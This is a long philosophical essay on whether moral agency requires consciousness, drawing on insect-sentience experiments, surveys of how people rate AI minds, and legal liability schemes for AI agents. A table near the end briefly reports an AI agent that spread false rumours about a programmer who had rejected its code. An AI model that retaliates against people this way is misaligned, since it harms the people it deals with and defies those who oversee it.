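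Véliz supports the second line of argument with Hume's view that beliefs alone don't motivate people. When we think about hurting someone, we remember what pain is like and flinch, which helps stop us. She calls feeling an "internal moral lab". She rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents because she thinks no machine could identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them without being sentient.

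Some of Véliz's supporting evidence is weaker than it was in 2021, when she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people can only program it. A language model may now change its answer when an email mentions that the tenant moved to get away from her brother. Véliz could reply that the email is just another input and that nothing in the model cares about the tenant. That may be true, but it repeats the second line of the argument and no longer supports it separately.

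She also says that a machine can only pursue proxies for what matters. If a programmer told it not to make people cry, it would wrongly avoid vaccinating a child who needs it. The programmer could add an exception for vaccinations, but there would always be another case. This is a serious problem for rule-based machines but not for a zombie, which would handle the crying child exactly as well as the nurse it duplicates.

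### Learning what "wrong" means

Raffaele Rodogno argued in 2016 that an agent needs moral emotions to grasp the concept of wrongness. He works within *neo-sentimentalism*, a family of theories that explain moral concepts through fitting emotions. Roughly, judging an act wrong means judging that guilt or anger would be a fitting response to it.

In an analogy Semler describes, a blind woman has a device that tells her the frequency of light coming from anything she touches. She can draw most of the conclusions about colours that sighted people draw. But sighted people also associate colours with moods, such as calm, and Rodogno thinks the woman can't grasp these associations because they depend on what the colours look like. Similarly, a being that doesn't feel guilt might learn to label acts correctly and still miss part of what "wrong" means.

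Semler thinks this demands too much. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and she might work out that red suggests anger because blood and fire are red. Even if she misses some connections, it is implausible that she has no concept of red. Semler compares her to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment, who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. According to Semler, the people who argue about Mary take for granted that she has the concept of red before she leaves the room.

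That does not yet follow. Some philosophers reply to Jackson that Mary acquires a new concept of red when she first sees it, and they can still agree that she already had another one. So there may also be two concepts of wrongness, one that comes from feeling guilt and one that doesn't, and Rodogno would have to show that moral agents need the first.

Rodogno's own theory complicates his case. Whether guilt is *fitting* depends on what someone did, and a magistrate can see that a driver ought to feel guilty without feeling guilty herself. Rodogno can answer that the magistrate must have felt guilty at some time to know what she is attributing to the driver. His case then rests on the claim that some experience is necessary, and Véliz's argument depends on the same claim.

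### Soldiers who act for the wrong reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser came to the question through autonomous weapons, which would choose and attack targets without a human decision. According to Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), they were dissatisfied with the usual objections to such weapons because those objections are contingent. For instance, a machine that can't tell soldiers from civilians now might be able to later. They wanted objections that better engineering couldn't remove.

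One argument that moral agents must be conscious is that no set of rules captures morality, so nobody can program a machine to make moral judgements. Its proponents add that moral judgement plausibly has a phenomenal quality. Semler replies that the point about rules concerns how people program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. This reply is stronger now that the most capable systems learn from examples instead of working through a moral rulebook.

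Their other objection is that a weapon that always picked the right target still wouldn't do so for the right reasons. They compare it to a racist who joins a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the laws of war and kills only people he is allowed to kill, but most of us would be unhappy about sending him. They also consider a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but is unmoved by moral considerations.

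Both of these soldiers are conscious. The first is troubling because of his hatred, which a machine presumably lacks, and the second because he doesn't care about the people he might kill. The machine is like the second soldier only if caring requires feeling, which is the point in dispute. The comparison gives us a reason to want weapons that act from moral concern, but it doesn't establish what moral concern consists of.

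Purves, Jenkins and Strawser don't call for an absolute ban on autonomous weapons. They allow that their objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than people do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks the weapons might, partly because fear and frustration wouldn't distort their decisions.

### Knowing that the act was one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller think that a machine could meet the control condition, but they see one real obstacle in the knowledge condition. A responsible agent must know that it is the one performing the act. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a woman is asked why she is ringing a bell and replies that she didn't know she was ringing it, which means she wasn't ringing it intentionally.

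Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue that moral responsibility takes more than knowing a fact about oneself, using the example of a woman called Marta. In their story, a substance changes the colour of people's noses if they have Covid. Marta takes it, looks in the mirror, sees no change because of a trick of the light, and goes to the cinema. On the way she hears a neighbour shout that Marta is going to the cinema with Covid. If she doesn't realise that she is that Marta, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong but doesn't know that *she* is. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller wouldn't hold her responsible. Philosophers call the missing kind of thought *de se*, or first-personal.

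They adapt another example from David Lewis. The robots C3PO and R2D2 are in a room, and both know every fact that someone could write down about the room, including that C3PO is talking and R2D2 is beeping. C3PO cannot learn from these facts that it is C3PO.

AI agents could easily get into this position. Suppose the letting agency runs two copies of the same model, and the office log records that copy 2 sent out a tenant's address. Both copies read the log and can explain what copy 2 did wrong, but to take responsibility, copy 2 must also recognise the act as its own. The agency could label each copy, but Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say that a name or tag isn't enough, and Marta did have a name. A functionalist might look instead at what each copy does next. If only copy 2 checks its sent emails and warns the tenant, it is at least using the information the way people use first-personal knowledge.

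Philosophers disagree about whether first-personal thought requires experience. Some explain it in terms of consciousness. Sebastián has argued elsewhere that its basic form comes from self-maintenance, the way living things keep up the conditions for their own survival. A few deny that first-personal thought is a special kind of thought. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller leave open whether consciousness is needed, though they object that appealing to it explains one mystery by a bigger one. Their argument therefore requires a moral agent to be self-aware, but it requires phenomenal consciousness only if first-personal thought depends on consciousness.

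### Semler's agent without experience

Semler imagines a team trying to build a robot that is a moral agent, with the single restriction that it can't have experiences. She then considers four capacities that a moral agent needs and asks whether the robot could have each of them without experiences.

To act, a robot needs beliefs, desires and intentions, but these states don't have to be felt. Kaitlyn's belief that Switzerland is a country explains why she packs her passport for Zurich, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without yearning for it. When Ambre intends to raise her arm, the arm may feel heavy, but the intention doesn't feel like anything.

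These examples show that a mental state can play its role without being felt. They don't show that a being with no experiences at all could have such states, and the philosopher John Searle would deny that it could. He held that only a conscious being's states have the intrinsic intentionality that Keshet finds missing in language models. Most philosophers who study mental representation now explain it without appealing to consciousness. On one such theory, an internal state represents a feature of the world if it corresponds to that feature and the system has come to rely on the correspondence to function. An ant's home vector would count as a representation on this theory, and so would many of a machine's internal states.

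*Moral concepts* are harder to explain without consciousness, because one of them is pain, and pain is a feeling. Semler answers that we also have a third-person concept of pain, which we use when we think about other people's pain. A robot with only this concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain changes what people do. It wouldn't know what pain feels like, but she thinks it would know enough to work out its obligations and meet them.

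The remaining capacities are *responsiveness to moral reasons* and *moral understanding*. People often notice suffering because it upsets them, but they can also learn about it from a description. The six abilities in Hills's account of moral understanding all involve reasoning and explaining, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires conscious experience.

Semler still has to deal with motivation, since Véliz thinks that a being without feelings would never be moved to do anything for others. Semler's first reply is that if feelings always moved us, everyone would act for their own pleasure, a view most philosophers reject. This doesn't work against Véliz, because a feeling can cause an action without being its aim. A man who helps a lost child because he feels sorry for her is trying to make her safe, not to get rid of the feeling.

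Her other reply is better. If a desire is a state that steers an agent towards something, then a being without experiences can desire the well-being of others. It might even have more desires about others than about itself, since it would not enjoy satisfying desires about itself.

### The zombie that offers to make amends

Semler finally imagines a zombie that has harmed someone. It knows that it did wrong, can give its reasons and explain why they didn't justify what it did, and offers to compensate the victim. It doesn't know what being harmed feels like, but she doesn't see why this one gap should excuse it.

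If the woman who shoved the man in the park were this zombie, he would still get a full admission, an explanation and the cost of his treatment. If he then found out that she had no experiences, he might well feel that her apology was hollow, because she had felt no remorse. Some theories of responsibility centre on emotions such as remorse and resentment, and Semler admits that their supporters won't accept her argument. She thinks everyone else needs to explain what the zombie is missing.

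She doesn't discuss an odd feature of the example, which is that an exact duplicate of a remorseful person would also say that it felt terrible, and would insist on it if anyone doubted it. A strict zombie feels nothing, so it would be wrong about its own mind. The robot in Semler's original thought experiment is a better test, because its builders could give it true beliefs about itself. It could say that it feels nothing, that it knows it did wrong, and that it intends to put things right.

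It is also unclear whether a being could have all four capacities and no experiences. If the right organisation is enough for consciousness, as functionalists believe, then a machine with the full set of human capacities would have experiences too. Even if moral agency requires consciousness, that requirement would then never exclude anything that met the other conditions. If consciousness depends on having a living body, as Véliz suspects, then a machine could have all four capacities without being conscious, and whether it was a moral agent would depend on whether moral agency requires consciousness.

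### Whether some experience is necessary

Véliz says that a moral agent needs some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, which it can extend to experiences it hasn't had. Someone who has never given birth, for example, can sympathise with a woman in labour.

Semler doubts that extending our own experience to others' helps much with moral understanding. Mel has been sad at times, but that doesn't mean she understands depression, and a depressed friend could reasonably object if Mel claimed to. A person who has never been a refugee can understand why it matters that someone is one. We think it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we have no idea what its suffering is like.

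Semler herself points out that everyone in these examples is conscious. Mel's case suggests that a little experience isn't enough to understand other people's troubles, but it doesn't show that someone could understand them without any experience.

The strongest argument for Véliz's claim is about where moral explanations stop. Suppose the man asks why it was wrong to break his wrist and is told that it hurt him. If he then asks what is so bad about hurting, an ordinary adult doesn't need to say anything more, because she knows from her own experience. Semler's robot could say that people hate pain, that it keeps them from working, and that almost everyone thinks it is bad. Someone on Véliz's side will say that the robot has listed pain's effects and people's opinions of it but left out what makes it bad.

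Semler responds that her opponents must explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, if the agent also knows when people are in pain and how much. They must also explain why having felt pain would help with the rest of morality. It isn't obvious, for example, that having felt pain helps anyone see what is wrong with rigging an election.

Many wrongs don't seem to depend on anyone's suffering. An executor promises a dying man that she will scatter his ashes at sea, then puts them in the bin, and nobody finds out. A landlord secretly reads a tenant's letters and does nothing with what he learns. If a robot could understand what is wrong with these acts, its lack of feelings would at most stop it from understanding cruelty and other wrongs that consist in hurting. It might be responsible for breaking a promise but not for causing pain. Utilitarians, who judge everything by its effects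 on well-being, would reply that promises and privacy matter only because breaching them tends to make people unhappy. So how much the requirement that moral agents be conscious rules out depends partly on which moral theory is correct.

Semler admits that nothing now in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim that it is possible is partly speculation. The lack of examples isn't strong evidence against her, because every uncontroversial moral agent so far has been a human adult, and human adults share many features that moral agency presumably doesn't require, such as having a liver. But consciousness is a much more likely requirement than a liver, so the lack of examples does give the case for requiring it some support. Semler says that her argument can be read more modestly, as shifting the burden of proof onto those who make consciousness a requirement, and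 it supports only that reading.

### What psychopaths lack

People with psychopathy seem to test Véliz's theory that moral agents must be sentient. They are conscious, and some are very intelligent, but they show little remorse or sympathy and can treat others terribly. They can report what other people consider wrong without seeming convinced of it. The philosopher Neil Levy argues that they aren't full moral agents, and Véliz agrees. This is consistent with her theory, because she claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency. She also cites evidence that psychopaths who can tolerate more pain tend to be more callous, and suggests that feeling less may be part of their problem, though a correlation doesn't establish this.

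Elisa Aaltola attributes psychopaths' moral failings to a lack of *affective* empathy, which means sharing what another person feels. Psychopaths are often good at *cognitive* empathy, which means working out what another person feels. She contrasts them with autistic people, who, on the research she relies on, share others' feelings but have trouble working them out. But Jeanette Kennett had earlier argued that autistic people lack empathy and can still deliberate morally, and concluded that empathy isn't necessary for moral agency. Because these descriptions of autism conflict, and autistic people differ a lot from one another, neither comparison is strong evidence about whether moral agency requires empathy.

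Other explanations don't involve empathy. Paul Litton points to psychopaths' wide-ranging problems with governing their conduct rationally. They may also understand morality well enough but not be motivated by it, in which case they may just be bad people. These explanations have different consequences for machines.

| What psychopaths may lack | Are they moral agents? | What follows for a machine that feels nothing |
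|---|---|---|
| Sharing others' feelings | No | It can't be a moral agent |
| Normal sensitivity to pain | Perhaps not | It is worse off than they are |
| Rational self-governance | Only partly, or not at all | It could be a moral agent if it governs itself well |
| Motivation to do right | Yes, but bad ones | It could be a moral agent, and perhaps a better one |

To separate the first explanation from the third, researchers could look for people who share few of others' feelings but plan sensibly, keep their commitments and learn from their mistakes. If these people treated others decently because they recognised other people's claims, affective empathy would look unnecessary. But they would still feel pain, boredom and pleasure, so no study of psychopaths can show what a being with no feelings could or couldn't do.

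### Corporations

Corporations come closer to being moral agents without consciousness, since a company has no experiences of its own. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit argued that groups can be agents, partly because a group's judgement can differ from the judgements of most of its members.

Suppose the letting agency has three directors and a policy of paying compensation if a faulty boiler made a tenant ill and the agency had skipped an inspection.

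| | Did the boiler make her ill? | Did the agency skip an inspection? | Should the agency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote on whether to pay, the agency refuses, even though it has answered yes to both of the questions its policy depends on. If they vote on the two questions and apply the policy, the agency pays, although two of the three directors think it shouldn't. An agency that wants to be consistent over time will often have to use the second method, and its conclusion is then its own and not that of most of its directors.

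The agency looks like a moral agent without consciousness. Someone who thinks moral agents must be conscious can reply that the agency's directors are conscious. Director A may have lain awake thinking about the sick tenant, and the agency can respond to her illness only because its directors can. Semler accepts that corporations have conscious members, so she doesn't rest her argument on corporations. She claims only that if corporations are not moral agents, it isn't because they lack consciousness.

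Suppose the agency gradually replaced all its directors and staff with software that applied the same policy to the same kinds of evidence. If its members' experiences made the agency a moral agent, it would have stopped being one at some point, perhaps without any change in how it treated its tenants, but it would still be one if only its organisation mattered. People are likely to disagree about this case as they do about Semler's robot, so corporations don't settle the question either.

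### Animals that feel

Sentience isn't enough for full responsibility. Toddlers are sentient but not fully responsible for what they do, and animals are a clearer example. A cat feels pain and pleasure, and it may notice that the bird in its mouth is struggling, but people don't think the cat is doing wrong. Himma counts dogs as agents but not as rational agents, because they can't deliberate about reasons. Even if insects feel something, the wasp in the park wouldn't be responsible for its sting.

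The same would be true of a machine. Suppose engineers made the delivery robot feel pain whenever something struck its bumper. The robot would then mind collisions, but only for its own sake. It might still drive over a sleeping man's fingers if they were soft enough not to hurt it. People could now wrong the robot, for instance by kicking it, so it would be a moral patient, but it would be no closer to being a moral agent.

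People ordinarily distinguish being conscious from being a moral agent. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller cite a 2007 survey in which people credited frogs with experiences but hardly any agency, and God with complete responsible agency but no experiences. This shows that people can make sense of a responsible being that feels nothing, but it doesn't show that such a being could exist.

### Whether current AI systems are conscious

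Anyone who thinks that moral agents must be conscious needs to know whether AI systems are conscious, and nobody knows. Véliz conceded in 2021 that she couldn't prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she said the same of rocks and put the burden of proof on those who claim that algorithms are sentient. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller wrote in the same year that we are very far from knowing what a system needs to be conscious. Researchers still don't agree on a theory of consciousness, and rival theories imply different conclusions about the same machine.

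A language model's statements about its experiences are poor evidence of whether it is conscious. It learned from the writing of people who have feelings and often describe them, so it would be likely to produce sentences about feelings whether or not it had any. Developers can also train it to claim or deny having experiences. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude leaves open whether Claude is conscious and does not treat Claude's reports about its consciousness as evidence, because training has shaped them.

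Some philosophers have suggested testing whether a system that has never encountered any talk of consciousness arrives at the idea by itself. This would be difficult with a language model, since somebody would have to remove every mention of feelings from an enormous amount of text. A negative result also wouldn't prove much, because cats have never come up with the idea of consciousness and hardly anyone doubts that they can feel pain.

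## Why insects and machines are treated differently

Suppose a wasp stings a man, and a minute later a delivery drone lands badly and cuts his hand with a rotor. Both sensed their surroundings, steered towards a goal and hurt him. Nobody seriously asks whether the wasp was responsible, but philosophers and lawyers do ask this about drones. If the man swats the wasp and it lies twitching, he may wonder whether it is suffering, but he is very unlikely to wonder that about a drone with a broken rotor.

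Doubts about machine consciousness explain why people don't pity drones, but not why they see drones as better candidates for moral responsibility than wasps. If a drone feels nothing, it should be a worse candidate than a wasp, or at least no better.

### Doing wrong and being wronged

People place both the wasp and the drone on two scales, one for being a moral agent and one for being a moral patient. The table gives a rough position on each scale for the seven test cases. The wasp belongs with the ant, and the drone with the delivery robot.

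| Case | Can it do wrong? | Can others wrong it? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No |
| Desert ant | No | Perhaps, if it feels anything |
| Delivery robot | No, though people can judge how it selects its routes | Almost certainly not |
| Toddler | Only just beginning to | Yes |
| Normal adult | Yes | Yes |
| Corporation | Arguably yes | Perhaps only through its members |
| Language-model agent | Disputed | Unknown |

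The toddler scores high only on the second scale, and the corporation may score high only on the first. If someone embezzles from a letting agency, its owners and staff lose money, and it is hard to see who else the thief has wronged.

The ant and the robot don't differ in moral agency, because neither can treat a person's injury as a reason to act differently. So the drone's abilities can't be what makes its responsibility a serious question. The ant and the robot do differ in moral status if insects feel something or have interests that count even without feeling.

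### How people judge minds

In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner showed people pictures and short descriptions of 13 characters, including a baby, a robot and God, and asked about the characters' mental capacities, such as feeling afraid. The answers varied along two dimensions: *experience*, the capacity to sense and feel, and *agency*, the capacity to plan and act. Agency in this sense requires more than agency in the minimal sense. People placed a sociable robot between a young chimpanzee and a five-year-old child for agency, but about level with a dead person for experience. Agency correlated with judgements of a character's capacity to do wrong, and experience with judgements of its capacity to be a victim of wrongdoing.

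Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, ran a similar survey with AI products that people can buy or use. Their 975 American participants each rated about half of a list of 26 things, 14 of them AI systems, on scales from 0 to 100. A robot dog called Jennie had the highest rating for experience among the AI systems, but it was far below the ant, the lowest-rated animal. Participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock. They also rated how wrong it would be to mistreat each thing, and placed every AI system between the rock and the ant.

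Participants rated a Tesla with Full Self-Driving software highest for moral agency among the AI systems, level with a chimpanzee but below a corporation and an adult. The Tesla may have rated highest because a car can kill someone. Skill at planning doesn't explain it, because participants thought Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, was the best planner of the AI systems but gave it a fairly low rating for moral agency.

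The moral agency rating, however, averages the answers to two questions: how morally wrong it would be for the thing to harm a person, and how much moral responsibility it would deserve for a bad outcome. Someone who thinks it would be terrible for a self-driving car to hit a child might give a high rating on the first question without thinking that the car could be at fault. Because the rating combines judgments of wrongness with judgments of blame, it doesn't show that people would blame a Tesla as much as a chimpanzee.

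### The case from insect brains

These surveys show what people think about ants and robots, and people could be wrong about both. In 2016 the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued from anatomy that insects have experiences. They started from the neuroscientist Björn Merker's theory that the basis of consciousness is in the midbrain, an ancient part of the brain beneath the cortex.

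According to *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Merker holds that the midbrain can support experience even without a cortex, because it combines information from the senses and turns the animal towards things that matter. Barron and Klein say that the insect brain's central complex does the same job. Both structures take in several kinds of sensory information, model the moving animal in its surroundings and guide its movements. They argue that if this is enough for experience in vertebrates, we should infer that it is enough in insects.

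Critics reject the claim about vertebrates. According to *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience*, there is strong evidence that people need a cortex to have experiences, and Merker's case relied on the movements of rats whose cortex had been removed and on people born without most of theirs. Movement is weak evidence because the two sides disagree about whether a creature can move sensibly without feeling anything.

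The argument may also apply too widely. The delivery robot combines its camera images and wheel counts into a model of itself moving through the streets, and it steers by that model. If building and using such a model were enough for experience, the robot would have experiences too. Barron and Klein could reply that the model must also serve the animal's own needs. *Phenomenal interface theory* describes how insects might meet that condition, since their brains attach value to what they sense and relate it to the state of their bodies. The robot monitors its battery, but it loses nothing when the battery runs flat. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the insect's needs as important to the argument as the structure of its brain.

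### Bees that put up with heat

Behavioural experiments provide a different kind of evidence. *Nociception*, the detection of something harmful such as heat, can happen without pain, as when a sleeping person's hand jerks away from a pin. An animal with only reflexes would presumably avoid the same heat in the same way every time.

Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, tested this with 41 bees from eight colonies. Each bee entered an arena alone and could drink from four feeders, two of each colour. The two feeders of one colour always held a 40 per cent sugar solution, while the other two held 10, 20, 30 or 40 per cent, depending on the bee's group. The bees first foraged with every feeder at room temperature. After a break, the researchers heated the two feeders that always held 40 per cent to 55°C and let the bees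 in again.

When all four feeders held the same solution, the bees took half of their drinks from the heatable pair before it was heated and 30 per cent once it was hot, so they disliked the heat. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more often the bees drank from the hot ones. They seemed to decide from memory. A bee landed on feeders without drinking 2.45 times on average on its first trip and only 1.09 times on its last, which suggests it had learned what the colours meant. Gibbons and colleagues conclude that the bees weighed heat against sugar in the brain, and that this is consistent with pain but doesn't prove it.

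The statistical evidence is modest. If heat made no difference, a trade-off this strong would appear by chance about 4 per cent of the time, just under the usual limit of 5 per cent. Every bee also encountered the heat in the second stage, so some of the change might come from practice with the feeders.

A bigger difficulty in using the result to separate insects from machines is that machines can make trade-offs too. The delivery robot already accepts a higher risk of collision when the safe route is slow enough. An engineer could easily add a heat sensor and a penalty for hot pavements, and the robot would then cross them only for urgent parcels. Nobody would take this as evidence of pain. So a trade-off can count as evidence of pain in a bee only because of something else about the bee, such as the nerve cells and evolutionary history it shares with animals we are already confident can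 suffer.

### Bees that roll balls

Lars Chittka, who worked on the heat experiment, also co-wrote *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025), which reviews a much wider range of behaviour. When researchers put small coloured balls near a nest, bumblebees rolled them around for long periods, although they got no sugar for it. They kept coming back and rolled the balls more as time went on, whereas bees soon abandon a flower that has no nectar. Young bees rolled the balls more than old ones, just as the young of many vertebrates play more than adults.

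Another experiment tested for something like optimism. Bees learned that a blue target had sugar water and a green one didn't. When they met a turquoise target, they hesitated longer than at the blue one but less than at the green one. Bees that had just had an unexpected droplet of sugar flew to the turquoise target sooner, as if they expected more from it. Bees that had been through a simulated predator attack were warier of ambiguous targets.

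Chittka and colleagues raise the best objection themselves. Many animals that receive repeated, inescapable shocks stop trying to escape even when they can. This looks like despair, but researchers have produced it in headless cockroaches. Chittka and colleagues reply that antidepressants relieve the condition in some intact insects and would be unlikely to help a headless one. That may be right, but nobody seems to have tested it, and a drug can change how a nervous system behaves even if the animal feels nothing.

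An older objection comes from a 1984 paper by Craig Eisemann and colleagues, which *Organic Edible Insects* describes. They reported that a locust went on feeding while a praying mantis was eating it, and concluded that insects don't feel pain, or at least not as vertebrates do. The locust's behavior is difficult to explain if insects feel pain much as people do. It is less of a problem for the view that insects feel something in some situations, and it may not tell us much about a bee at a hot feeder.

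Bees also groom their wounds for a long time. *Honeybee Sentience* treats this as a protective reflex rather than evidence of pain, but adds that the trade-offs meet the standard the European Union used to extend its rules on animal experiments to octopuses and squid.

No behavioural experiment could settle by itself whether insects are conscious. Overgaard (2021), in *Insect Consciousness*, points out that there is no accepted empirical method for answering this question, and the disagreement among theories of consciousness is as much a problem for insects as for machines. In 2024 a group of scientists and philosophers signed the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which holds that there is at least a realistic possibility that insects have conscious experience. The evidence supports a claim of about that strength. That possibility is enough to make pulling the wings off a wasp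 wrong, since the person who does it gains nothing that could justify the risk of making it suffer.

Some people would condemn harming insects even if insects felt nothing. *Towards Bioethical and Functional Standards in the Slaughter Methods of Edible Insects*, a 2026 review, mentions the Jain principle of non-violence towards all living beings and approaches to animal welfare that consider whether an animal can function and cope. On these views, a wasp has interests because things can go well or badly for it as a living thing.

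### When a person and a machine behave alike

In October 2026 the philosopher Louis Longin and colleagues published a study in *Cognition* of five experiments with 1,092 participants in the UK. Participants read short scenarios in which an agent responded weakly or strongly to its surroundings, for instance to sounds or to other people's emotions. Some read about an artificial agent and others read the same scenario about a human.

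Stronger responses earned higher ratings for both humans and AI. But according to SciTechDaily's *AI May Seem Human-Like, but That Doesn’t Mean People Think It’s Conscious*, participants rated even the most responsive AI as less conscious than the least responsive human. The gap was much smaller when they rated how aware the character was of its surroundings. Exame's *IA pode agir como gente* (2026) adds that humans still received higher awareness ratings when the responses were strongest.

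*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) defines awareness as a system's ability to take in information, keep it and use it in pursuing a goal. By this definition, the ant and the delivery robot are both aware of a kerb, which implies nothing about what either of them feels.

The gap in consciousness ratings needn't reflect prejudice against machines. Participants already knew that the human was conscious, and they knew from their own case that a man who doesn't look up when somebody drops a plate is still having experiences. With the AI, they had little to go on except the scenario. It makes sense to give different ratings to identical behaviour if you know more about one of the characters.

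A better test for prejudice would add a third character, such as an unfamiliar animal, that behaves in the same way. If people rated the animal well above the AI, the difference would be due to its being alive.

Other surveys that seem to contradict Longin's are mostly compatible with it. The University of Waterloo describes a survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, in which a majority thought ChatGPT might have some capacity for consciousness, and people who used it more were more likely to think so. Someone can believe this and still rate ChatGPT far below a human being. *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness* reports experiments in which 3,455 participants attributed very little consciousness even to imaginary future systems that nobody could tell from humans.

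One explanation is *essentialism*, the belief that things have a hidden inner nature that makes them what they are. According to *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, people attribute such a nature to living things by default, but not to inanimate ones. If they also think experience is part of that nature, they will deny that a silicon machine has it, however the machine behaves. This would explain the ratings but give no reason to think they are correct.

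### Reasons that justify the difference

Being alive is a good reason to take the wasp's suffering more seriously than the drone's, if we treat life as evidence of the capacity to suffer rather than a requirement for it. Wasps have nervous systems, they evolved under pressures that gave other animals pain, and a wasp that ignores damage dies. None of this is true of the drone, but that doesn't show that a machine could never suffer. If engineers copied a bee's brain in hardware, connection by connection, and the copy traded off heat against sugar for the same internal reasons as the bee, being made in a factory would be a poor reason to dismiss the possibility that it suffers.

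The wasp's interests are an even stronger reason to treat it differently from the drone, because they don't depend only on what we can infer about its feelings. Damaging a wasp makes things worse for the wasp itself, judged by what it needs to stay alive, whereas damaging the drone makes things worse for its owner.

These reasons concern only the second scale, and neither would make the drone a better candidate for responsibility. The usual explanation is that machines do jobs governed by human rules. Aviation rules require the drone to keep clear of people, and a human courier who cut someone's hand would have broken a duty, but no rule limits where the wasp may fly.

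This justifies holding the drone's conduct to a standard, but having a standard to meet is not enough for responsibility. A guide dog also has a job and a standard to meet, and a dog that leads its owner into traffic is a bad guide dog but is not guilty of anything. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, makes a related point about parrots in *The Limits of Artificial Agency*. She defines responsibility as something that the moral agents in a society assign to one another to uphold that society, which implies that they are peers. Parrots maintain large societies of their own and take part morally in human households, but she says they will never take part in human law.

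Bryson sorts things by whether they can know the law and carry it out, and by whether they are unique and vulnerable. These criteria roughly match the two scales. Most people and many corporations meet both. Animals are vulnerable but can't know the law. Intelligent legal software could know the law but, like a shell company, isn't vulnerable in the same way. Most artefacts can't know the law and aren't vulnerable. Bryson groups badly designed AI systems that have no automatic backup with animals, because somebody could destroy them for good. She advises against building machines to which we would owe anything.

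Some machines, unlike insects, can also talk. The drone can't explain itself any better than the wasp can, but a language-model agent can answer a complaint, and people can test how it responds to new moral reasons. That justifies taking its moral agency seriously as a question. But fluent conversation also makes people see intentions whether or not they are there, which explains why so many people skip the test. According to *Rethinking personhood and agency*, people thank voice assistants and get frustrated with computers as they would with a person.

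The most important difference is probably that the drone has makers. When it cuts the man's hand, he can ask the company why it flew so low, and an engineer can change the next version. Nobody designed the wasp or sent it into the park. This justifies asking who is responsible for the drone's accident, but the people who could answer for it are the company and its engineers. Much of the interest in whether the drone itself is responsible comes from a worry that the company will use the drone as an excuse. Discussing their ratings, Ladak and colleagues warn that people who see a self-driving car as a moral agent may blame its developers less.

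Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call an arrangement in which responsibility is lost in this way an "ethics sink". They argue that ethics sinks in government offices result from design decisions about the technology and the institution. For example, an office can decide whether to keep records of what its software did and whether to name the official who must answer for it.

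Drones change faster than wasps, which is another justified reason for treating them differently. Next year's drone might run on a language model and negotiate with the people underneath it. It makes sense to work out in advance what would make a machine responsible, but that is a reason to ask about machines in general, not about this drone.

### Pigs on trial and dogs with owners

Courts have sometimes put animals on trial. In his 1906 book *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals*, E. P. Evans collected records of European trials, many of them from the late Middle Ages. In 1457 a court at Savigny in Burgundy sentenced a sow to hang for killing a five-year-old boy. It spared her six piglets because nobody had proved that they took part. Insects could be defendants too. In 1587 the villagers of Saint-Julien, in the Alps, brought a case against the weevils in their vineyards.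 The weevils had a lawyer, and the villagers offered them a piece of land.

Historians disagree about what the people at these trials thought they were doing, but a trial couldn't serve any purpose that required the sow to understand it. She couldn't have known she was breaking a law, and the hanging couldn't teach her or other pigs anything.

The rule that owners answer for their animals is older than these trials and outlasted them. Roman law made the owner of an animal that did damage either pay or hand the animal over. Under the traditional English rule, someone who kept a bear had to pay for any injury it caused, however careful he had been, while a dog's owner had to pay if he knew that it tended to bite. Courts can apply such rules without deciding what goes on in the animal's mind, because the person who has to pay is the owner, who can take precautions such as buying a muzzle.

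In 2026 Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, proposed treating AI agents in a similar way, an idea he developed with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain and the computer scientist Joshua Joseph. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) describes their "Canine Agentic Framework", which is based on how dangerous an agent is and how "domesticated" it is, meaning how far a responsible person controls it.

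| | Has a responsible owner | Has no responsible owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian: an airline's chatbot that promised a discount the airline didn't want to honour | Fox: an agent that spread false rumours about a programmer who had rejected its code |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull: a military AI system | Wolf: an agent that can empty someone's cryptocurrency wallet |

Someone hurt by a Pomeranian or a pit bull can sue its owner, but someone hurt by a fox or a wolf has nobody to sue. The framework borrows these categories from medieval English law, which, according to Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, used them to manage risk and assign responsibility, not to pass moral judgement. One strength of the framework is that a court could apply it without knowing whether any machine is a moral agent.

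Weinstock wants agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners and permissions. A bank's website could then block any agent without a tag, and a shop might let it browse but not buy. He suggests legal liability like that of corporations for agents that nobody can trace to a person, with insurance pools or public funds to pay victims.

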